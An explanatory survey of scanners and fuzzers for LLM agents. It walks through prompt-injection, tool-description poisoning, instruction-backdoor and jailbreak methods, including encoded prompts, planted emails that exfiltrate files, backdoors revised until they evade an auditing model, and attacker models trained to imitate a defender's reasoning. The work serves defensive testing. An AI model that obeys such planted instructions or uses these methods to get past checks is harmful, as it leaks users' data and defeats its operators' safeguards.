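In most conventional programs, whether an input reaches a sink depends on the code and the data it receives, but in an agent it also depends on the model's output. The source code often contains only an instruction to run whichever tool the model names, so static analysis may find no link between a request and a dangerous tool, even though a suitably worded request will make the model call it.

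The model may also refuse code that opens a remote shell even if it allows AgentFuzz's test code, which does something trivial, such as printing a number. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to turn each of the 34 findings into a real attack. All 34 attacks worked, but 14 needed extra text to overcome the developer's instructions or the model's safety training, and five needed a way around restrictions on the code.

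Some developers had tried to prevent the attacks with instructions to the model. Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent, for example, included an instruction to reject requests that contained potential security risks. A scanner could not reasonably count this as a sanitiser, since the protection depends on the model recognising the attack. LLMSmith's developers found that even prompts with no security purpose could interfere with an attack. PandasAI surrounds each question with a long description of the data, which sometimes drew the model's attention away from a short attack.

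The findings are also specific to the model and its settings. AgentFuzz's tests used GPT-4o with its randomness set to zero. Another model, or the same one at ordinary settings, might choose a different tool for the same prompt. A developer who upgrades the model could therefore open or close a path without changing any code.

AgentFuzz also does not test whether an outsider could attack the email assistant by planting an email. Its attacker is a user who types prompts, so it could show that an employee can run code on the server. The code after the model is the same in both cases, but an outsider must also get the model to follow instructions in material it was only meant to read.

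A failed attack is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a taint finding, because the flaw remains in the code and a better prompt or a different model may reach it. Fixing the flaw is often easier than determining whether it can be exploited. For example, a calculator tool can replace `eval` with a function that handles only numerical expressions, so that a manipulated model can't use the tool to run arbitrary code. Isolation takes more work and can be incomplete. Some agents in the study ran code in a container but left dangerous functions outside it, in the part that interprets the model's reply. Code inside a container may also be able to read the key that the application uses to pay for its model.

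### Running out of memory or disk space

An agent is also open to denial-of-service attacks, which can make it unavailable to its users by exhausting its memory or disk space. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentDoS, a fuzzer for such attacks.

One example is an agent that downloads files for literature reviews. It limits each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 megabytes, and each chat to about ten turns, but it never deletes the files. An attacker can fill the disk without breaking either limit by repeatedly opening new chats and requesting more downloads.

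A scanner therefore has to know when the agent releases what it has used. AgentDoS distinguishes three cases:

- The agent releases the memory or disk space after one request, so a single prompt has to exhaust it.
- The agent keeps it until the chat ends, so an attacker can build up consumption over many turns.
- The agent never releases it, so an attacker can build up consumption over many chats.

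AgentDoS decides which case applies by reading the code that handles a request and the code that deletes a chat. If a file remains after both have run, the agent never releases it. AgentDoS also discards operations that users cannot influence or that have a size limit. For the rest, it generates prompts much as AgentFuzz does, but also scores each prompt by the share of memory or disk space it uses. If the agent releases that memory or space after each request, the score is based on peak use. Otherwise, it is based on what remains in use after the chat, since this accumulates.

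AgentDoS counts an attack as successful when the agent stops responding. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 widely used agents tested, and 15 of those flaws have received CVE numbers. The paper reports a precision of 100% and a recall of 94.7%. AgentFuzz found only 7.9% of the flaws in the same benchmark because it did not check for heavy use of memory or disk space. A clean result from one fuzzer is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is free of the kinds of flaw that fuzzer was not built to find.

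The email assistant could have the same fault if it kept a copy of every attachment it opened. Ordinary engineering measures, such as a total storage quota and a rule for deleting old files, would fix this. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, because one that may download only three documents can't finish a long review.

### Known flaws in installed components

Some flaws in LLM software do not depend on what the model writes. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "LLM-in-the-loop" and "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities in a dataset of 116. Ordinary version scanning can find published flaws in components.

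For example, LLMSmith's developers found that Langflow, a program for building LLM applications, had a web address that was meant for checking code but could also execute it. Langflow restricted when the code would run, but an attacker could bypass the restriction with a suitable web request. Exploiting this flaw, CVE-2023-40977, requires no prompt injection.

A scanner with access to the application's files can read component versions from the list of installed packages. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent, instead identifies AI software from a server's web responses, much as Nmap identifies other services, and then looks up published flaws in that software. An exploit framework can add a module that demonstrates one of these flaws.

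Version scanning can report vulnerabilities that attackers can't reach, as it does in other software. For example, the email assistant might include a version of LangChain with a known flaw in the function that answers questions about spreadsheets, but never use that function. Searching the application's code for the function's name would remove many of these false alarms. Liu, Deng and colleagues found candidate applications with a similar search, looking on GitHub for projects that mentioned any of six vulnerable functions.

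Software can also remain vulnerable after a fix. LlamaIndex fixed a code-execution flaw, but the same researchers then bypassed the fix through another library. They list no CVE number for the bypass, so a scanner that relied on CVE records would have reported the fixed version as safe.

### Tool servers and skills

An agent's components may include tools that somebody else runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an application connect to a server and get a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The application passes this information to the model. A skill, which serves a similar purpose, is a package of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads when a task needs it.

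A tool's description documents the tool for developers, but it is also part of the model's prompt, which makes it a convenient place to plant instructions. Suppose the company connects its email assistant to an outside tool for converting currencies. The description explains the conversion, then adds that every request must include the text of the latest payroll email in a notes field. An employee who asks for an invoice total in euros gets the correct answer and probably never sees the description, while the owner of the tool's server receives the payroll email.

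A scanner for tool servers can check each tool's description, code and permissions. In the description, it looks for invisible characters or instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose. In the code, it can look for the same paths as in any program, such as a tool input that reaches a system command. It can also list permissions, such as access to files, passwords or the network. Checking these separately is not enough, because a malicious tool's code and permissions can look normal. For example, a currency tool's code may only receive a field called "notes", and network access is normal for a tool that looks up exchange rates. Its description reveals the problem by asking for something that a currency conversion does not need.

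Rule-based scanners compare the material with a list of suspicious patterns. They need little computing power, give the same result each time and can show which rule a tool broke. But they may miss a reworded instruction or flag a harmless backup tool because it reads private files. An LLM-based scanner uses a model to check whether the description, code and permissions are consistent. It can detect suspicious instructions even when the wording is unfamiliar, but its results may vary from run to run. The attacker's text is also part of the model's input and may contain instructions addressed to the scanner.

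AI-Infra-Guard uses a model to examine the code of MCP servers, in addition to its version checks. MCP-Scan, which the security company Invariant Labs released in 2025, checks the descriptions of a user's installed tools. It also stores a fingerprint of each description and warns the user if the description changes, because a server can provide a harmless description during the scan and a different one later.

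Some attacks are hard to recognise because the tool still does its job. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) altered ordinary tool servers so that they drew the agent into long exchanges before it finished its task. This raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times, and standard monitoring often missed it. The experiments used simulated tools in a controlled environment, so the increase may differ in a real product. The paper recommends comparing an agent's tool use with its normal behaviour, which requires monitoring after installation as well as a scan beforehand. *Clawdrain* (2026) studies the same kind of attack through skills for the OpenClaw agent, and notes that there is little evidence from real deployments.

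### Hidden instructions in customised models

Services such as OpenAI's GPT Store let people publish a customised model by writing instructions for an existing one. Users normally cannot read those instructions, so whoever writes them can hide an instruction backdoor, a rule that makes the model behave differently when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a customised code reviewer could report flaws correctly but call any program safe if it contained a particular piece of unusual syntax.

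Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, tested how well GPT-5.4 could find such backdoors. They gave it the instructions from three earlier attack methods and asked whether each contained a backdoor, repeating every test five times. The model caught all the examples from the method that stated its trigger openly and missed 20% from each of the other two. It raised no false alarms on clean versions of the same instructions. However, the clean versions covered only two simple tasks, classifying sentiment and doing arithmetic, so they give little indication of how often such a check would flag a complicated but legitimate skill.

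The researchers also tried asking the customised model itself whether it had a backdoor, which a user can do without access to the instructions. This check missed 40% of the examples from the two subtler methods. It is weak in any case, because the attacker wrote the model's instructions.

They then built an attack that adapts to the check. One model writes a backdoor, and the target model reports whether the instructions look suspicious, whether the normal task still works and whether the trigger has its effect. The first model uses these answers to write the next version. In the best case for the attacker, all of these backdoors escaped detection. The auditing model had done well against instructions written without querying it, but an attacker who can query a similar model can keep revising until the instructions pass.

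## How scanners send prepared attack prompts

Static analysis cannot show whether the email assistant will reveal its system prompt or follow a planted instruction, so a tester has to send attack prompts to the running application and check the replies. Scanners automate this, many with a library of prewritten prompts. The scanner garak, which NVIDIA maintains, is a clear example because it separates the parts of the job.

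### The parts of garak

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe four kinds of component:

- A generator connects garak to the target. Despite the name, it does not write attacks. It passes on a prompt and returns the target's text, so it can connect to a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial service or any Python function.
- A probe contains the prompts for one kind of failure, or the code that produces them.
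- A buff alters a probe's prompts before garak sends them, for instance by paraphrasing them, encoding them, or translating them into another language and back. It can also change the model's settings.
- A detector scores the replies, either by looking for particular words or with a trained classifier.

A harness connects these components. It determines which probes run and passes the replies to the right detectors.

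This division saves work much as Metasploit's separation of exploits from payloads does. Researchers often publish attack code that needs many changes before it runs outside their own experiment. Once someone rewrites it as a probe, other garak users can try it on their own targets.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the documentation for version 0.15.0, lists 21 families of probes. Some contain well-known jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Others try to get the model to continue a slur, reproduce its training data or recommend a software package that does not exist. By default, garak runs every probe it has. A run works roughly like this:

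```
connect to the target through a generator
for each selected probe:
    prompts = the probe's prepared prompts
    if the tester has chosen buffs:
        prompts = the altered versions that the buffs return
    for each prompt:
        send it 10 times
        write every reply to the report log
    for each detector that the probe names:
        score every reply
        copy each failure, with its prompt, to the hit log
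        print PASS or FAIL and the number of acceptable replies
write a summary page
```

A few probes do not follow a fixed list of prompts. One, which NVIDIA labels a prototype, uses a small language model to converse with the target and steer it towards toxic replies. The hit log records which prompts have worked, so it can supply new training data for that model.

### One probe against the email assistant

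Suppose the company wants to know whether encoded text gets past the email assistant's safeguards. One standard encoding, base64, rewrites any data with 64 ordinary characters. A filter that looks for forbidden words will not find them in base64, but a model may decode the text and act on it.

The tester sets up a copy of the assistant with a test account and invented emails. They then write a short configuration file for garak's general web connector with the assistant's web address, a login token, where the prompt belongs in each request, and which response field holds the reply. Finally, they select the encoding probes.

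Each prompt contains a harmless phrase in base64 and asks the assistant to decode it. If the probe has 84 prompts, garak collects 840 replies, and the detector searches each one for the decoded phrase. Suppose it finds the phrase in 42 of them. The report line would contain roughly this:

```
encoding (base64)   FAIL   acceptable replies: 798/840   failure rate: 5%
```

The failure rate is more useful here than the word FAIL, which garak prints if even one reply is unacceptable. But the rate could mean either that five prompts succeeded almost every time or that 42 prompts succeeded once each. The tester can check the hit log to see which happened. If a few prompts account for most of the hits, the tester can look for what they have in common.

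The tester also has to decide whether the failure matters. An employee might reasonably ask the assistant to decode a piece of text, so decoding a harmless phrase does no damage. But it shows that a filter for plain words may be easy to bypass. A sensible next step would be to encode a request that the assistant refuses when it is written in ordinary English.

In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to these probes than an older GPT-3 model, which was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. This is probably because ChatGPT could decode more formats, so a high failure rate on these probes is partly a sign of a model's ability.

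The encoded prompts also arrive through the chat box, as if an employee had typed them. To test a planted email, the tester has to put the attack in the inbox and watch the outgoing mail. A connector that only sends prompts and reads replies can't do either. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not deal with problems in the wider system, such as code execution or weak access controls.

A tester can partly get around this limitation because a generator can be any Python function. The function could put each prompt in a test email, ask the assistant to summarize the inbox, and return the reply and a record of any mail sent. A detector could then search that record for a planted marker. But the tester would have to write the function, which is the hardest part of the test.

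### Prompts written for one application

A general library has to suit any target, so its prompts cannot mention the email assistant's tools or the company's suppliers. The open-source tool promptfoo has a language model write prompts for each application. In *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents*, Klein (2025) presents this approach as a step beyond the fixed prompt lists of early red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

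According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the tool uses the tester's description of the application's purpose to guide the attacks it writes. Plugins produce the attacks, and strategies determine how to deliver them. For the email assistant, a plugin might produce a request for payroll files, and a strategy might wrap that request in a jailbreak. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, an OpenAI model writes the attacks by default, but users can choose a different one. Another model grades the application's replies.

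NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* demonstrates promptfoo on a deliberately vulnerable chatbot with three tools, which check the weather, fetch company documents and send email. Only administrators are supposed to use the document and email tools, but the chatbot's code doesn't enforce this rule and only adds a note about the user's role to each message. One generated prompt, written as if from someone new in procurement, named the document tool and asked for a file of airline contract rates. The chatbot returned what it presented as the file's contents. A general library of attack prompts would probably not contain this one, because it names a function in this chatbot's code.

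The chatbot passed 93.33% of the tests, or 86.66% after NVISO corrected for a successful attack that the grader had missed. These percentages are consistent with two successful attacks in 15 tests. When NVISO added a strategy that keeps revising its prompts, the corrected pass rate fell to 73.3%, which would be four successful attacks in 15. The two extra successes could easily be chance, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the strategy helped.

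Generated prompts depend on the developer's description of the application. If a developer forgets to mention that the email assistant can run Python, the prompts may never test that ability. The prompts may also differ between runs, so a better score after an update could be due to easier prompts. To compare two versions of an application, a team should save one set of generated prompts and send it to both.

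Microsoft's PyRIT gives testers a great deal of control but leaves more of the work to them, because they have to write and maintain the attack scripts. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recommends it to security teams that want to script attacks over several turns in Python.

Giskard has a wider purpose, combining an open-source library for testing AI applications with a commercial red-teaming platform. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Giskard was not focused on security and had only a small set of red-teaming probes. Their judgement may no longer hold, since they were describing an early version of a rival tool.

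The tools also differ in how they fit into a release pipeline, the automatic checks that new code goes through before it reaches users. A team can keep promptfoo's configuration file beside the application's code and run the tests whenever the code changes. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* describe an export in SARIF, a format that many code scanners use. They also describe risk scores from 0 to 10 that a team can use to block a release. NVIDIA packages garak for its evaluation system, NeMo Evaluator.

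| | garak | promptfoo | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Mostly the people who contribute probes, in advance | A language model, for each application | The security team, with its own scripts |
| Description of the application | None needed beyond how to connect | A written account of its purpose | Whatever the team puts in its scripts |
| Conversations over several turns | Mostly single prompts, with a prototype attacker that converses | Yes, through strategies designed for conversations | Yes, as scripted by the team |
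| Use in a release pipeline | Command line, or a container for NeMo Evaluator | Configuration file, command line and checks on proposed code changes | The team can run its script as one of the checks |

### Releases and a change of owner

All four projects were active in late 2026. Agent Security Index, which took its dates from GitHub on 9 November, lists PyRIT 1.1.0 from 4 September, garak 0.17.1 from 16 October and promptfoo 0.125.1 from 25 October. Giskard's latest release, also from 25 October, was version 1.0.6 of its giskard-agents component.

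In the year's biggest change, OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company behind promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the tool open source and continue supporting a range of model providers, and said that more than 350,000 developers had used it. By April, the project page listed promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still under the permissive MIT licence.

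In June, OpenAI (2026) recommended promptfoo to users of Evals, its service for scoring model outputs, which it was winding down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the service shuts down on 30 November. Users who switch to promptfoo have to recreate their evaluations, and OpenAI warns them to validate any recreated grader before relying on it, particularly one that uses a language model.

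A major model vendor therefore owns a tool that its customers use to test its models and its competitors'. The open licence makes this less worrying, because anyone can inspect the code or publish a modified version. But under the default settings an OpenAI model writes the attacks, and users can't inspect that model in the same way.

### Connecting to the application

To scan a commercial model, a tester often needs only the model's name and an access key. A company's own application is harder to connect. Geoff Walton, who tests software for the security company TrustedSec, recalls in *LLMHaxor Update* (2026) that a year earlier, using PyRIT or a similar framework on a client's application required writing adapters first. With newer tools, including garak, he often only has to adjust the format of a request. He still has to keep sessions alive, obtain access tokens and detect when they expire.

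A scan report can make an application look secure if the access token, a temporary proof that the user has logged in, expires during the scan. If the token lasts one hour and the scan takes three, the application may reject most of the prompts. A detector that searches for forbidden words will probably find none in a login error, so the application passes those tests. NVIDIA's documentation describes a dummy target that always returns empty text. This target also passes forbidden-word tests, but it fails tests that require an answer, such as those in which the model should reject a false claim.

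Some products renew the token automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *OAuth2.0 Token Refresh for Target Authentication* describes this feature for long scans. Scanners can also send prompts faster than the application accepts them, which causes another kind of error that a detector might mistake for a safe reply. In January 2026, Promptfoo added a scheduler that adjusts the number of simultaneous requests to fit a provider's limits.

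In conversations of several turns, some applications expect the whole transcript with every request, while others store the earlier turns and expect only the newest message. According to Promptfoo, its tool sends the whole transcript by default, and the tester has to change a setting for applications that store it. With the wrong setting, an application may receive the earlier turns twice or not at all. If the earlier turns are missing, an attack that builds up over five messages would reach the model as five unrelated messages, and its failure would be weak evidence that the application can resist it.

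Each test should start a new session. Otherwise, a jailbreak from one test could still be in the conversation during the next, and the tester would not know which prompt had caused a failure. Promptfoo can generate a separate session ID for each test case, but the application has to use it.

Many chat applications now send their replies in pieces over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. Walton's tool, LLMHaxor, works through Burp Suite, a widely used program for testing websites, but the part of Burp Suite it relied on could not handle WebSockets. He added a proxy that combines the pieces into one ordinary web response. Promptfoo's *Browser Provider* avoids dealing with the connection format by typing each prompt into the web page and reading the result there. It can use a browser in which the tester has already logged in.

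Walton's clients sometimes require him to work on a machine they provide, which may have no internet access. A scanner that needs many software packages or a commercial model to write its attacks may be unusable there. LLMHaxor runs from a user's home directory without special permissions and can use small language models on an ordinary processor.

### Testing the wrong layer

Walton also warns that testers who format messages incorrectly may not be testing the layer they intended. The most obvious mistake is to test the model alone. The commands in NVIDIA's introduction to garak specify a model directly, so a newcomer could easily scan the model behind the email assistant and believe they had scanned the assistant.

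That scan would leave out the system prompt, the inbox, the tools and any filter on the replies, so it could overstate some risks and miss others. The bare model might write abuse that the assistant's filter would have blocked, and it could not send a contract to a stranger because it has no email tool. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, recommends testing the real agent with its system prompt, tools and safeguards, since risks such as data theft appear only when the tools are present.

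As a precaution, testers can ask a harmless question that only the complete application can answer, such as the total on an invoice in the test inbox. A correct answer shows that prompts are reaching the assistant and that it can read its data. Repeating the question throughout the scan would also reveal an expired login.

### What a fixed library is good for

Fixed prompts work well for regression tests, which check whether a change has brought back an old fault. If the company upgrades the model behind its email assistant, the team can send the same prompts before and after. The upgrade probably caused any large change in the number of failures. Strands Agents' documentation recommends keeping every case that broke the agent and running it again after a fix.

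A library of known attacks is also useful because attackers have the same prompts. If a famous jailbreak still works on an application, anyone can copy it from a website and use it without any particular skill. Such a failure deserves attention even if the team has found cleverer attacks of its own.

The third advantage is breadth. A garak probe can send thousands of prompts in one run, which lets a security team with little experience of language models see which kinds of failure to investigate. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak for this kind of exploration and say that using its results as a benchmark is pointless because users configure each run differently. A team can still compare its own runs if it keeps the same configuration, but it should not compare its failure rate with one a vendor advertises.

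### Why prompts age

Published prompts become less informative as model developers fix the problems they reveal. Derczynski and colleagues compare this with the "rot" of datasets in machine learning. Scores improve, but a shrinking share of the prompts represents the attacks that models currently face. The prompts may also end up in a model's training data because they are on the web.

Derczynski and colleagues trained their own attacking model on a public collection of red-teaming conversations from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They call this data "somewhat stale" because other developers had already used it to train models against such failures.

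If a vendor trains its model to refuse 500 published jailbreaks, the model may learn to recognise the tricks behind them, or it may learn little more than their wording. Either way, it would pass a scan that uses the same 500 prompts, but it would be likely to resist a new jailbreak only if it had learned the tricks. A pass therefore shows only that the model resisted those exact prompts in that run.

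Derczynski and colleagues argue that prompt sets become outdated, but they do not measure how fast. A newer model can also fail more often than an older one, as it did in NVIDIA's encoding example, so a team that deletes a probe because current models pass it may miss a failure in a later model.

Buffs can keep prepared attack prompts effective somewhat longer. A paraphrase may use wording the model hasn't seen, but it usually keeps the same trick, which the model may have learned to refuse. New probes help more, but they also become public once someone adds them to an open-source library.

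Conventional signatures last longer because the software they describe stays the same. Nmap's pattern for an old version of Sendmail remains useful as long as somebody runs that version. The vendor of a hosted model can change it overnight, so last month's scan may describe a model that the application no longer uses. A company can make some of its own prompts last longer by keeping them private, but it still has to send them to the vendor whenever it tests an application that uses a hosted model.

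## How tools generate attacks that adapt to the target

In an adaptive attack, the attacker or the attacker's program revises the input in response to the target's behaviour or defences. A human attacker, for example, would read the target's reply, guess what went wrong and try something else. A scanner with a fixed list of prompts, by contrast, sends the next prompt regardless of how the target replied to the last one.

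In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li had leading language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of runs in which an attack succeeded, was 0 to 1% when only the attacker's first message counted. It rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could read the earlier replies.

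The defending model started afresh in every round, so the attacker could not gradually weaken its resistance over a long conversation. Some of the increase may still be luck, because the attacker had 15 attempts instead of one. In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separated luck from learning by having an attacking model either make independent attempts or read each result before writing the next attack, with the same number of queries in both cases. The model succeeded in more scenarios when it read the results, especially when the number of queries was large.

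### One loop and five ways to search

Most adaptive tools run some version of this loop:

```
candidates = starting inputs
until the budget is spent:
    parent = choose one of the candidates
    for each variant of the parent, written with the feedback so far:
        reset the target to its starting state
        result = run the target with the variant
        if the oracle confirms that the attack reached its goal:
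            save the variant and the log
            stop, or continue and look for a different attack
        otherwise:
            feedback = score the result
            keep the variant if it seems worth revising
```

The oracle determines only whether an attack succeeded. For the email assistant, it might check whether the test account sent a document to an outside address. Nearly every attempt against a well-defended assistant fails this check, so the search also needs feedback that distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts.

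| Method | What it needs | Feedback | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation fuzzing | Starting prompts and a way to alter them | Whether the attack worked, or whether the target did something new | After a set number of runs |
| PAIR | An attacker model, a judging model and the target's replies | The reply and the judge's score | At a high enough score or the last permitted revision |
| TAP | The same as PAIR | The same, but the tool also uses the scores to drop weak attempts | At a high enough score or the maximum depth of the tree |
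| GCG | The target's weights, the numbers that determine its output | The probability of a chosen reply | After a set number of steps |
| Reinforcement learning | A model to train and a great many practice attacks | A reward for each success | Training ends with the computing budget; each later attack has its own limit |

### Mutation fuzzing

Mutation fuzzers for LLM applications often have a language model reword prompts, as AgentFuzz does, because random character changes would turn them into nonsense.

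Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, tested assistants that read web pages for a user and can click links. Cohen's fuzzer has a model rewrite a malicious page, opens the page in an isolated tab and starts the assistant, for example by pressing its "summarize" button. Each page contains a link that the assistant has no reason to click, so a click shows that the attack worked. The model then receives the result and writes another page.

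All the assistants blocked the simple starting pages. By the tenth round, even the best ones failed in 58 to 74% of cases. These figures are preliminary and fit poorly with the same paper's formula for the fuzzer's success, which gives about 90% at that round.

A fuzzer that records only whether each attack succeeds learns nothing until the first success except that its attacks have failed. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative signal by recording which tools the agent calls and in what order. Many conventional fuzzers instead keep an input if it reaches a new branch of the program's code. Branches reveal little about an agent, because the important choices happen in the model and the surrounding code may run the same lines whether the agent reads a file or overwrites it.

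Applied to the email assistant, VeriGrey would work roughly as follows:

1. The tester supplies an ordinary request, such as a summary of the day's emails, and an attacker's goal, such as sending out the payroll file.
2. VeriGrey plants a simple instruction in an email, runs the assistant and records its tool calls. If the attack fails, the record may show only that the assistant searched the inbox and read the messages.
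3. VeriGrey selects a planted email, decides how many variants to make from it and runs each one.
4. If a variant achieves the goal, VeriGrey saves it as a vulnerability. If a variant fails but makes the assistant open the document store, that is a new sequence of tools, and VeriGrey keeps the variant for further changes.

Models have become good at ignoring instructions unrelated to the user's request, so VeriGrey mutates the planted text to make the attacker's task look like a necessary step in the user's task.

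Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for office work, banking, travel and the chat program Slack. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, VeriGrey outperformed a fuzzer that had no record of tool calls by 33%. VeriGrey did clearly worse with the tool-call feedback switched off, so the gain came partly from that feedback and not only from better-written mutations. In a second test, which started from ten malicious skills for the OpenClaw agent, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten when the agent used Kimi-K2.5 and of nine when it used Claude Opus 4.6.

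PAIR and TAP can work from the target's replies alone, which are usually all an outside tester gets. A company can easily log the tool calls of an agent it has built as well.

### An attacker model that revises its prompt

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has one language model attack another. The tester gives a goal to the attacker model, which writes a prompt. The target replies, and a judging model scores how close the reply came to the goal. The attacker model then uses the reply and score to write a new version. Researchers developed PAIR for jailbreaks, but the same steps work for a planted email if the tool can put each version in the inbox.

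A tool that keeps revising one prompt can get stuck on its first idea. If the first prompt makes a false claim of authority, the next ten may be variations on that claim. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR by developing several ideas at once and discarding the weakest.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted TAP to agents that read planted text. Their version has these steps:

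1. The attacker model writes three different injections.
2. The tool plants each one and runs the agent. A judging model scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10, according to how far it seems to intend to follow the injection.
3. The attacker model receives the score, the response and any tool calls, and writes three variations of each injection.
4. The tool keeps the eight best and discards the rest.
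5. The tool repeats this to a depth of five, or stops early if the average score passes a threshold.

The score gives credit for partial progress. For example, an attack fails if the email assistant says it will forward the contract and then uses the wrong address, but the injection is worth another revision.

The attacker model may refuse to help. In tests with GPT-5-mini, some attempts produced no injection, and a few produced an injection that warned the target not to trust it. The researchers presented the task as a defensive security assessment and had the judge give refusals the lowest scores. Together, these changes cut the share of failed searches that ended in an empty or refused injection from about 47% to 23%.

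### Searching for tokens instead of sentences

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) does not try to write sensible text. It looks for a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads as units, that makes a chosen reply more likely. If x is the attacker's string and y is the reply the attacker wants, GCG searches for the x with the lowest loss:

loss(x) = −log P(y | everything the model receives, including x)

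P is the probability that the model outputs y. For each position in x, GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce it. It tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG can attack an open-weight model directly but not a hosted one.

Hofer and colleagues placed 15 such tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it, then ran 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. For y, they chose a sentence that announces the action, such as a promise to delete the files, rather than the exact tool call, because the call uses many tokens and a small formatting error breaks it.

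Both methods also have a task-universal version for an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask. In this version, GCG minimises the total loss over several tasks, while TAP uses the average score. An attacker who plants an email would often need this version, since the employee might ask for a summary one day and for a missing invoice the next.

### TAP against GCG

Hofer and colleagues tested both methods on 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. AgentDojo's own program checks the final state of the simulated inbox or bank account, so the result does not depend on the judging model that guides TAP. That model often predicted success for attacks that then failed.

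Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, task-universal TAP succeeded in 45.2% of test runs and task-universal GCG in 24.1%. With injections written for one known task, the figures were 44.6% and 23.0%. A task-universal search took about 2.4 hours with TAP and almost 22 hours with GCG.

TAP did better than GCG, even though GCG had access to the target's weights. GCG's gradient may not have helped much. When the researchers replaced it with random proposals on two of AgentDojo's four domains, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% with the gradient.

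TAP's success rate depends heavily on the attacker model. It was 45.2% when GPT-5 wrote the injections and 10.7% when GPT-5-mini wrote them. A low success rate in a scanner's report can therefore come from either a weak attacker or a strong target, so the report is hard to interpret if it does not name the attacker model.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack than Qwen3-4B. Task-universal TAP succeeded against GPT-5 in only 4.7% of runs, although it broke 30% of the combinations at least once in four separate searches. Qwen3-4B often followed planted text that imitated a system alert, sometimes on the first attempt, while GPT-5 usually ignored such text and continued with the user's request. The injections that did work on GPT-5 built on the user's task, and VeriGrey's mutations use the same idea.

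### Do attacks transfer between models?

An attacker might develop an injection on a small open-weight model and use it on a hosted one, without sending the hosted model a series of suspicious attempts. Hofer and colleagues tested this by trying GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models.

The injections kept much of their effect within the same model family. Task-universal injections succeeded in 47.5% of runs on the original model and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B. Success rates were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but task-universal injections reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

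These results apply only to GCG. Its strings exploit details of one model's weights, so unsurprisingly they often fail on other models. An injection in ordinary language might transfer better, but the researchers did not run the same test for TAP. Injections did transfer between some tasks, but those that TAP developed against GPT-5 with office, banking and chat tasks never worked on travel bookings.

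A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the same method might succeed if it could adapt to the new model.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP do not change the attacker model during a search, so it begins each new target from scratch. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model on many practice targets, rewarding it when an attack succeeds and adjusting its weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

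Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains an attacker against increasingly robust targets, which takes a lot of computing beforehand but reduces the number of attempts needed later. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran CtH on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, a newer and larger model than the one Hofer and colleagues attacked. CtH succeeded on its first attempt in 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for a well-known fixed injection.

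GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. It learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train against each other. According to Wallace and colleagues, each round works like this:

1. The system selects a task for a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly write text, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, for instance to make the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
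3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, examines the result and revises the draft as often as its limits allow.
4. Programs and judging models check that the attack obeys the rules. An attack that alters something an outsider could not reach earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the final attack into the defender's task. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the task.
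6. Training updates both models.

The defender must still do the user's work to get its reward, so it cannot simply refuse everything. As it improves, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Early in training, GPT-Red used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it planted text that imitated the defender's reasoning, and defenders sometimes continued from this false reasoning as if it were their own.

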